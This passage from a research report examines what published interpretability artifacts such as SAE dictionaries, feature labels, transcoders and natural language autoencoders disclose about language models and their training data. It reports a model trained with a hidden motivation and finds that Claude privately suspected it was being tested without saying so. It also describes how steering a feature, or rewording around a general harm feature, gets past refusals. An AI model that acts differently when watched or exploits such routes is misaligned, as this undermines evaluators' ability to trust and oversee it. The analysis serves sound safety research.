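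A probe can transfer poorly between models even when their activations translate well. Sudakov and colleagues trained a probe on one model to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions, then applied it to activations translated from another. Its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.69, close to the 0.65 to 0.66 from simple relative-depth matching. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also finds that better alignment between two models doesn't mean better probe transfer. In its tests, probes based on the difference between two class averages transferred best. A holder who used an open model's activations to predict the score from a closed model's monitor would probably get only a rough estimate.

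### A closed frontier model and a small open one

The closest evidence from closed models comes from embeddings that companies sell through their APIs. Gorbett and Jana trained a news-topic classifier on Google's Gemini embeddings, then tested it on OpenAI embeddings translated with a map fitted on the same kind of news text. It was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.6% on Gemini's own embeddings. With a map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy was 85.9%, and on another classification task it fell from about 99% to 53.5%. These embeddings are final outputs, so the results don't show whether a frontier model's inner layers can be translated.

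A linear map from a small model to a larger one also can't cover the whole target space. From 4,096 dimensions it can reach at most 4,096, a quarter of the space if the closed model has 16,384. Chen and colleagues measured how much a map degrades prediction by starting to process a text in one Gemma 2 model and finishing in the other. Going from the 9-billion-parameter model to the 2-billion one raised the prediction loss from 2.52 to 2.73, while the reverse raised it from 2.36 to 3.28. A single direction can still transfer, as the Qwen3 result shows, but a behaviour that only the larger model has may have no counterpart in the smaller one.

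A developer with a closed model and an open sibling could measure how well directions transfer between them without exporting any internals. It could fit maps between the models on public text, translate directions for harmless behaviours such as the language of a reply, and publish how much of the effect of the closed model's own directions the translated ones reproduce. The developer would have to keep the maps private, because anyone who had them could translate every direction they found in the open sibling, including ones the developer had never looked for.

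## Do feature labels reveal hazardous knowledge or training data?

Feature labels are useful even to someone with only text access. They show which topics a model represents and give some idea of the text used to train the dictionary, but they contain almost nothing about how to do anything dangerous. The example texts that researchers publish beside the labels are riskier because they are copied word for word from a corpus.

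### How researchers label millions of features

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the model sees texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in another set contain the labeled concept, and researchers check how well the marks agree with the feature's real activations.

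A label can be wrong because the feature also fires on unrelated texts, or because it stays silent on many texts that do contain the concept. The corresponding measures are

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present}).$$

Claude 3 Opus rated the specificity of the Claude 3 Sonnet features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

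A developer can publish a feature's label, its example texts and its direction separately. The direction matters only to someone who can steer the model, but they can use it to get past some refusals. When Templeton and colleagues set a "scam email" feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a fraudulent request for money that it normally refuses to write.

### Features for hazardous topics

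The published feature labels for Claude 3 Sonnet include biological weapons and the steps involved in building a nuclear weapon. In their warning about such features, Templeton and colleagues distinguish between, for example, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They weren't surprised to find these features, since the training data covers these subjects and models were already known to produce harmful content when users bypassed safety training. The excerpts they printed for the bioweapons feature are general warnings about bioterrorism and contain no instructions.

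Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, is a better test of whether features can locate hazardous knowledge. Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). For biology and cybersecurity, WMDP also includes a "forget" corpus of hazardous text and a "retain" corpus of safe text.

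In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for features that fire often on the biology forget corpus and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features fired, they set it to a negative value. They tested this on two small open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, counting only the questions that the unmodified model got right in all 24 orderings of the answers. For Gemma 2B, that left 172 of 1,273 biology questions.

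Changing 10 to 20 features made Gemma 2 2B fail many of its questions. These changes lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, an existing method that fine-tunes the weights, but they worsened predictions on ordinary web text less.

One feature, which responds to text about evolution, mutation and selective pressure, doesn't appear to be where the model kept the knowledge. When Farrell and colleagues switched it off, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with over 99% probability. The answer changed only when they pushed the feature to about −20, well outside its normal range. In Gemma 2B, replacing the features' directions with random ones suppressed the knowledge just as well, so the features there seem to have served as detectors that triggered a disruption. In Gemma 2 2B, random directions worked much worse,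 so the features' own directions mattered. In both models the knowledge remained in the weights.

Labels alone are enough to find features of this kind. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes searches for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of open models. Each search returned 20 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary. Some fired on words such as "bacteria" and "infection" in the hazardous biology texts, or "encryption" and "security" in the cybersecurity ones. The researchers could use these features for unlearning without a forget corpus. But such words also appear in ordinary textbooks, so the features identify the subject rather than the dangerous part of it.

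### Compared with asking the model

An outsider with text access can ask the model the WMDP questions. Gemma 2B answered 44% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Such a score is more direct evidence of what the model knows than any feature label provides.

Someone who can change activations doesn't need a dictionary either. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations without SAE features. On the open model Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than one point.

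Labels are more useful for finding topics that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In one evaluation they discuss, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. But a reader can browse a list of labels without a question in mind, and might notice an unexpected cluster of features about a particular pathogen or software product, then question the model about it.

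Labels could also show that a model represents a subject it refuses to discuss, though for most subjects that is a safe assumption. An outsider might learn more from labels when a developer says that it filtered hazardous material out of the training data. Many detailed features on the filtered subject would be a reason to doubt the filter. Their absence would prove little, because a dictionary can lack features for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

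A feature's effect on the model's output is probably more sensitive information than its topic. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general harm feature that also fires on texts about credit-card theft, slurs and violence. An attacker could infer that this refusal depended more on general signs of harm than on the chemistry, and reword the request accordingly. This use of the finding is speculative, and Templeton and colleagues did not test it.

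### What labels show about the corpus

Peng and colleagues list features from dictionaries trained on different collections of text. One collection, speeches in the US Congress, produced the labels "Postal Service or postal reform", "the national debt or debt ceiling" and "North Dakota or its communities". Most readers could guess the source from these labels. Labels can therefore reveal the kind of text used to train a dictionary, including its main languages and subjects.

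The dictionary may be trained on a different corpus from the model. For Claude 3 Sonnet the two corpora were very similar, so the feature labels probably reveal something about the model's training mix. Synthetic data would be harder to recognise, because a feature for stock chatbot phrases could come from text the developer generated or from chatbot conversations people posted online.

A feature's presence also roughly indicates how common its concept is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical corpus of one trillion tokens.

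| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Mentions needed for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | just under 970,000 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | just under 370,000 |
| 34 million | 11.7 million | just under 85,000 |

A concept with a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the others is therefore probably mentioned between 85,000 and 370,000 times. This estimate is very rough, because chance also affects which features a dictionary learns, but it suggests that even 34 million features are far too few to single out ordinary documents. A name that occurs in one document will almost never get its own feature, though text repeated hundreds of times in the corpus might, since all of its tokens could count towards the total.

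The threshold is much lower for a small corpus. In one billion tokens of customer conversations, about 85 mentions would be enough, so a dictionary trained on such data could have features for individual customers or internal projects.

Larger dictionaries can also separate people more cleanly. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four small models on facts about invented authors. They then suppressed the features that responded most to one author and compared the damage to that author's facts with the damage to the others'. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio rose from 3.1 with about 4,000 features to 6.1 with about 64,000. In GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly. The researchers used the facts to choose the features, so the results don't show that an outsider could have discovered the authors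 from a dictionary.

### Example texts

Templeton and colleagues took their example texts from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, not from Anthropic's internal training data. Many of the excerpts are recognisably film subtitles and forum posts, but this does not show that Anthropic trained Claude on subtitles.

Even public excerpts can contain personal information. The excerpts for a Los Angeles feature include phone numbers and an email address. If a developer drew its examples from private data, similar excerpts would disclose customers' details or licensed text without an attack.

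Steering can also make a model output names. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for code errors, the model produced a made-up error message containing a real person's name, which they redacted. They don't say whether the name came from the training data.

### From an explanation to the training data

Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, have helped researchers trace one behaviour to specific training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case from *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the model replied in Russian to a distressed message, sent at 3 a.m., that mentioned a glass of vodka. The explanations, including those for tokens before the word "vodka", suggested that the model had taken Russian to be the user's first language. Replacing vodka with champagne didn't remove the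 association.

This led the researchers to faulty fine-tuning examples. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages. An outsider with only the explanations could have guessed that something was wrong with the multilingual data, but could not have found the examples.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated auditors that could not see the training data identified this motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This suggests that explanations can sometimes reveal what training taught a model, though these auditors failed most of the time and could also study the model itself.

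Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes invent details. One explanation referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. A name or quotation in an exported explanation is therefore poor evidence that it appeared in the training data.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. No published study seems to have tried this with SAE features. Besides the dictionary, the attacker would need the model's activations, or at least its feature activations, on that text.

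The attacker may have an easier route through the interface. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses only the probabilities that the target and a reference model give to each token of the text. It concentrates on the tokens that the target fails to predict, because that is where memorisation shows most clearly. Any test of SAE features should therefore measure what they add to an attack like this one. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, define the added leakage as

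$$\Delta = M(\text{outputs and explanation}) - M(\text{outputs only}),$$

where $M$ is the attack's success and everything else stays the same.

Oksuz and colleagues surveyed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, nine of them on membership inference. The results vary widely. In one study, the accuracy of an attack on a classifier of brain recordings rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also saw which small changes to an input would alter the decision. In another, similar information helped on some datasets but hardly at all on others.

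Only one of the 25 studies involved an artifact that someone could download and keep. In that study, Naretto and colleagues found that a simple model built to imitate and explain a classifier can leak more about membership than the classifier itself. As with a dictionary, the developer can't limit how often someone who holds the imitation model uses it. But the imitation model predicts the classifier's decisions, while a dictionary can't predict anything about a text without activations. The survey found very little work on language models, so its evidence is a reason to run the test on SAE features but doesn't help predict the result.

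Researchers could use an open model with public training data to test whether feature activations help an attacker identify training texts. They would give one attacker only the output probabilities and another both the probabilities and the feature activations, then compare how many training texts each identifies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### When a label is wrong

Errors in labels limit what a holder can learn. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its feature only when the feature fires very strongly, which the post estimates, by eye from a graph, at under 10% of activations. Claude 3 Opus judged the bridge irrelevant to a typical text that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues note that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, which supports the label as a description of the feature's main effect.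 But that doesn't help a holder who sees the feature fire weakly on a private text and wants to know what the text is about.

The same post compared 22 safety-related features from the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with the published list for the largest and found seven related features. The nuclear weapons feature had no counterpart. A commenter objected that the published list was probably incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

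Labels also depend on the text researchers use to write them. The evolution feature in Gemma 2B reached an activation of 10.9 on WMDP biology text but only 2.6 on ordinary web text, where it fired on passages about adaptation and survival. A label based on the web text would not show that hazardous biology activates the feature about four times as strongly. Dictionaries for models with random weights also receive convincing labels, so a label's good score doesn't prove that the model learned the concept.

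### What a developer can hold back

The simplest precaution is to take example texts from public corpora, as Templeton and colleagues did. This keeps excerpts from exposing private data but makes some features harder to understand. Their public corpora contained none of the chat-format text used to fine-tune Claude, so the examples may not clearly show what features related to that text do. For hazardous subjects, the milder public examples may also fail to show a feature's strongest use, as they would for the evolution feature.

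Developers can filter the examples as well. Removing names and contact details does little harm to research, but removing all of a feature's examples does more, because readers then have to trust a label that may be wrong. Templeton and colleagues did not link to the examples for the general harm feature because the content was unpleasant. As a result, outsiders cannot check what the feature responds to.

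A developer could also withhold whole features. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) removed 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information, then tested two models on both the public and the private questions. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning, so the public questions could stand in for the private ones. A developer could likewise check whether results from the published features also hold for the withheld ones.

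Deleting only a feature's label protects little if its direction stays in the file. In Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. For example, features for vaccines, particular diseases and immune responses lie near an immunology feature. Someone with the file could therefore guess a missing label from the labels of nearby features. Deleting the direction as well prevents this, but researchers studying how the model handles dangerous biology would lose the features they need most.

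Publishing a smaller dictionary makes the released features less specific. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature, which becomes two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. A smaller dictionary reveals less about rare subjects, but it is also less useful for studying them.

A developer that also exports feature activations could cap large values, hide some of them or add noise. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried such measures on explanations of image classifiers and reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Such measures might work less well on SAE features because researchers often need the features' exact strengths.

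Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee a formal limit on the influence of any one record. Oksuz and colleagues explain that this guarantee extends to anything computed from the protected model alone. It does not cover a labelled dictionary if researchers used the private training texts to build it or choose its examples, because those steps use the texts again without added noise.

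## What have labs published about closed models, and what have they kept back?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published labels, example texts, diagrams and test results for their closed models, but not the dictionaries and transcoders used to produce them. In 2024, Anthropic gave a general reason for withholding some details of Claude 3 Sonnet but did not mention the dictionary. The case for withholding is strongest for natural language autoencoders, because each contains a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains.

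| Model | Published | Kept back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Training method, feature pages, steering examples | Dictionaries, model size, some plot units, the real tokenizer | "Safety and competitive reasons", with no mention of the dictionaries |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Training method, feature pages, autoencoders for GPT-2 small | GPT-4 autoencoder | None in the announcement |
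| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Attribution graphs, training guidance, interface code | Cross-layer transcoder | None in either paper's account of the method |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and others (2026) | Explanations, test results, training code, autoencoders for open models | Natural language autoencoders for Claude | None in the announcement |

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features. They published the loss function, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how they rescaled activations before training. They also published numbered web pages for the features they discuss, with texts that activate each feature at various strengths.

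*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and says that some decisions in the paper reflect this, "such as" not reporting the model's size, leaving units off certain plots and using a simplified tokenizer. Withholding the dictionaries could be another such decision, but the statement doesn't mention them. A dictionary would reveal the model's hidden dimension, which would considerably narrow the estimate of its size.

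When it announced the research, Anthropic responded to the worry that people could use features to make models more harmful. It said that its users can't manipulate features, and that people with a model's weights have much simpler ways to remove its safeguards. Both points would also apply to a published dictionary. Neither covers people who can steer a model without having its weights, and Anthropic has offered limited access of that kind.

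For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let anyone talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, a service for adjusting a subset of Claude's features in experiments. The terms banned attempts to bypass Claude's ethical training and let Anthropic monitor use and revoke access at any time. Developers could test what a feature does, but Anthropic kept the vectors. The sign-up form doesn't offer access to activations, which developers would need to see when a feature fires.

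Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up on the research by testing whether steering could reduce social bias. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) includes the model's answers at different steering strengths for feature 24442848, which has the same number in the original paper. Readers can therefore follow one feature across publications without having its direction.

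### GPT-4

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024) introduced a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Readers can browse texts that activate GPT-4's features, but they can download autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose weights were already public.

The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. The researchers trained the GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. For each token, they kept the $k$ strongest features and set the rest to zero. In a large sample of text, 7% of the features never fired, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

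Gao and colleagues measured what the autoencoder misses by replacing GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions and running the remaining layers on them. OpenAI reports that the modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder looks far better on a more common measure, where it scores 98.2%. This measure compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the prediction loss by 10 nats, for example, a score of 98.2% would still leave 0.18 nats of damage, which can take a lot of extra training to make up. Both figures also depend on the rest of GPT-4, which someone with only the autoencoder wouldn't have.

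Gao and colleagues also published a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 autoencoder with $n$ features fails to explain:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

Outsiders can use the formula to estimate how much a GPT-4 dictionary would miss without having the dictionary. With 16 million features ($n$) and 128 of them active per token ($k$), the estimate is about 23%. The formula's second term doesn't depend on $n$ and accounts for about 18 percentage points, so adding features could remove only the other 5. The formula assumes training has converged and $k$ is small compared with the hidden dimension.

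### Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model responds to one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, made using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

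A graph like this describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features inside the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Anthropic's researchers published interactive versions of the graphs, with example texts from open datasets. To help others replicate the method, Ameisen and colleagues published guidance on training the transcoders, details of how they prune the graphs and code for the interface. Other researchers can therefore make graphs for open models, but they can't make a new graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku or repeat the Sacramento test.

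The published examples are a selection. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases in the paper are successes. An outsider can't try other prompts to see how often the method fails or whether the failures have anything in common.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training minimises the average of

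$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

so an explanation counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer keeps the whole architecture. Researchers give it a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and it generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a learned linear map with an offset.

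Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a token. The researchers first train both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that allow accurate reconstruction, and the share rises to 60% to 80%.

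Anyone who received an NLA for Claude would therefore have a complete language model fine-tuned from Claude. The verbalizer and the reconstructor together would have about 1.7 times as many weights as the original if the NLA were built for activations two-thirds of the way through the model. Training changes the weights, so they wouldn't be exact copies, but the recipient wouldn't need any of the recovery methods that other artifacts require. The recipient could presumably fine-tune the verbalizer to answer ordinary questions again, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't test this.

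One experiment suggests that the copy also keeps knowledge from the original's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation, which had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. They left those documents out of the NLA's training data, yet its explanations sometimes named the study. The knowledge could have come from the activations the NLA was given or from its initial weights, which they note contain implicit knowledge of the documents.

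Anthropic released the code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Its announcement doesn't explain why it withheld the NLAs for Claude, but the way NLAs are built is reason enough for a company with closed weights to withhold them. Other groups can train their own NLAs for open models with a moderate amount of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

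Some published results for Claude bear directly on safety testing. In 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding actions, NLA explanations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so in its answers. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. If these figures are right, Claude's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Outsiders can't check the figures, because they would need both Claude's activations and the NLA.

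Outside researchers apparently can't reproduce one of the behaviours that the NLA was supposed to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that described a reward for even numbers and then asked for an odd one, and it answered 42. They found that this result depended on particular sampling settings and apparently couldn't be replicated through the public interface.

### Probes and steering vectors

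Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe steering vectors from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. To make them, researchers subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a matching prompt which stated that the model was being tested. They then added or subtracted the vectors at every layer. On six evaluations, adding the vectors increased signs of test awareness in NLA explanations, and subtracting them reduced those signs.

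The paper describes how to make and apply the vectors, including a strength that generally kept the model's writing coherent. Anyone with access to a model's activations could make similar vectors, so publishing the originals would add little for most researchers.

Much the same is true of monitoring probes. Kramár and colleagues draw on earlier designs that use attention, moving averages or sparse autoencoder features, so researchers can build on each other's probes without exchanging weights. The cyber misuse probe from Alfano and colleagues applies a fixed policy on what counts as misuse and works only with one model's activations, so its weights would be of little use to an outside researcher without access to those activations.

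The labelled data would be more useful for checking the probe's accuracy. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label passages and excluded the unlabelled ones from both training and evaluation. An outsider would want to know whether the excluded passages were unusually hard to judge.

### What outsiders can work out

Minor details in published papers sometimes reveal more about a model than the researchers emphasise. For example, Gao and colleagues wrote that they used a layer "five-sixths of the way" through GPT-4. If that fraction is exact, the number of layers in GPT-4 is a multiple of six. The fraction for GPT-2 small, three-quarters, is exact, since layer 8, counting from zero, is the ninth of twelve. But the researchers may have rounded the fraction for GPT-4.

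The tokenizer is another example. Templeton and colleagues used a simplified one in 2024, but an acronym example in Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that their model's tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token. That paper is mainly about an 18-layer research model, so this may not be true of every Claude model.

Someone could also use feature pages to build a similar detector in an open model. They could run the published example texts through that model and fit a probe to predict how strongly the Claude feature fires on each one. The probe would give them a direction in the open model, not in Claude. They couldn't solve for the Claude feature's encoder weights, because the pages show the feature's activations but not the vectors that produced them.

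The pages are also a poor guide to which features most affect the model's output. In two examples that Templeton and colleagues examined closely, how active a feature was had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much the output changed when the feature was removed. A measure based on the model's gradients had a correlation of 0.81, but outsiders can't compute that measure.

Attribution graphs disclose more, at least in principle. Let $a_s$ be the activation of feature $s$. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of the arrow from $s$ to a later feature $t$ as

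$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} \big(W_{dec}^{s\to\ell}\big)^\top J_\ell\, W_{enc,t}.$$

Here $W_{dec}^{s\to\ell}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $W_{enc,t}$ is what feature $t$ reads, and $J_\ell$ describes how information travels between them with attention held fixed. A reader who knows $A_{s\to t}$ and $a_s$ can divide the first by the second to get $w_{s\to t}$.

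The values of $w_{s\to t}$ between many features in one layer and many in a later layer form a table. If $J_\ell$ is the same for every entry, the table is a product of two matrices that share the hidden dimension $d$, so its rank is at most $d$. Carlini and colleagues' attack on logits used the same property. The singular values of a large enough table would give $d$, and factoring the table would give the features' reading and writing directions up to an unknown mixing.

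The published graphs contain far too few arrows for this. For $d = 4{,}096$, the table needs at least 4,097 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often has tens of thousands of arrows. At 50,000 arrows each, filling the table would take more than 300 graphs even if every arrow filled a new entry, and most arrows would belong to other pairs of layers. The attention patterns, and therefore $J_\ell$, also change from prompt to prompt. A service that drew unlimited graphs on request would be a more realistic risk than a few dozen examples in a paper. All of this is a derivation, and nobody seems to have tried the attack.

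### Is the withholding worth its cost?

The main drawback is that outsiders can't test the labs' claims with controls the labs didn't run. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues compared dictionaries for open models with random baselines, which did surprisingly well. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can repeat those checks on Claude or GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges that many of GPT-4's features are hard to interpret and that it lacks good ways to check whether an interpretation is valid, which is a good reason for more people to examine those features.

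Outsiders also can't extend the work. Templeton and colleagues think Claude 3 Sonnet may have orders of magnitude more features than they found. An outside researcher who suspects that the model has a feature for a particular kind of deception can look through the published features, but can't search the whole dictionary or train another one on data chosen to bring that feature out.

The case for withholding is also strong, even if no one has shown that a dictionary leaks weights. A developer who withholds a file can still publish it later, but can't recall it after that. The chosen-input attacks on transformer blocks appeared only in 2026, so a developer who judged a transcoder safe to publish in 2024 would have been guessing about future attacks.

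A dictionary may also be more useful to an attacker than a few steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues compared seven features with vectors made from only one or two examples of the same concept. The vectors worked about as well in two cases. In the other five, including one related to making methamphetamine, only the feature steered the model usefully. The researchers chose cases where feature steering had already worked, which favours the features, and they say that vectors made from more examples might do as well or better. But a file of millions of directions could still be useful to customers of a steering service that returns no activations, since they can't make vectors from examples themselves.

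I find competition a more convincing reason for withholding the model's size and the plot units than for withholding the dictionary. A rival can't simply apply Claude's dictionary to its own model, because the two models use different coordinates. A rival could use the method, but Anthropic and OpenAI both published a good deal of it.

Researchers also lose less than it may seem when a lab withholds the dictionary. With only the file, they could study the geometry of the features, but without activations they couldn't see when a feature fires or what changing it does, so they couldn't repeat most of the experiments in these papers. For that, outsiders would need a way to run the closed model on prompts of their choice and change its features. Anthropic's steering service offered part of this without exporting any vectors.

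## What do the releases for open models show?

Since 2024, developers have published thousands of SAEs and transcoders for models whose weights anyone can download. Even if these releases had caused no known harm, that would be weak evidence about closed models, because someone who wants to misuse an open model can work directly from its weights. The releases are more useful as test material, because researchers can hide an open model's weights from a second team, give that team the artifacts, and measure how much of the model it recovers.

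### The main suites

Lieberum and colleagues published more than 2,000 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in August 2024. *Llama Scope* followed two months later with 256 SAEs and transcoders for one Llama model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) covers a single layer in each of two chat models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader suite, and *Qwen-Scope* came out in May 2026.

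| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Features per SAE | Transcoders | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Attention, MLP and residual stream at every layer of 2B and 9B; residual stream at three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | One set, for 2B | Same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining data | CC BY 4.0 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three sites at every layer | 32K and 128K | Every layer | SlimPajama, a public corpus | Not stated in the paper's main text |
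| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, chat versions | Layer 19 of 8B, layer 50 of 70B | About 65K for 70B | None | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations | Llama 3.3 licence for 70B |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat | The same three sites at every layer | 16K to 1M | Every layer; cross-layer ones for 270M and 1B | Same mix as Gemma 3's pretraining data; chats for the chat versions | CC BY 4.0 |
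| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32K to 128K | None | The Qwen Team's private pretraining data | Not named in the paper, which bans some uses |

The width of Goodfire's 70B dictionary is an estimate based on its file size. The *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* file is 4.3 GB, which is enough for about 65,600 features at 32 bits per number and a hidden dimension of 8,192.

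These suites take a lot of compute and storage to make. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations.

### Warnings, filters and terms of use

Google's researchers present the suites as a way to help safety research. Lieberum and colleagues hope that people will use them to find new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), among other things, and McDougall and colleagues repeat the suggestion. Neither paper's main text discusses how someone might misuse the artifacts. The CC BY 4.0 licence allows almost any use that credits the source, although the Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence.

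The Qwen Team is more cautious and acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. Its terms forbid using the tools to produce harmful content, or to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research, and violators automatically lose their authorisation. These terms may give the company legal grounds to act, but the company can't delete copies people have already downloaded. The ban on interference is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which promotes the SAEs as practical tools for changing how models behave.

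Goodfire went furthest in filtering the artifacts. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. Those figures include dead features, so they don't show how many features Goodfire removed for safety. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which appear in the chatbot conversations used for training. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (McGrath) adds that the company filters the inputs and outputs of its steering service. Safety researchers can ask for the removed features.

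Filtering a dictionary does little when the model is open. Suppose Goodfire removed feature $j$, with activation $f_j(x)$ and decoder direction $d_j$. In an ordinary ReLU dictionary, the other features don't change, so the new reconstruction error is

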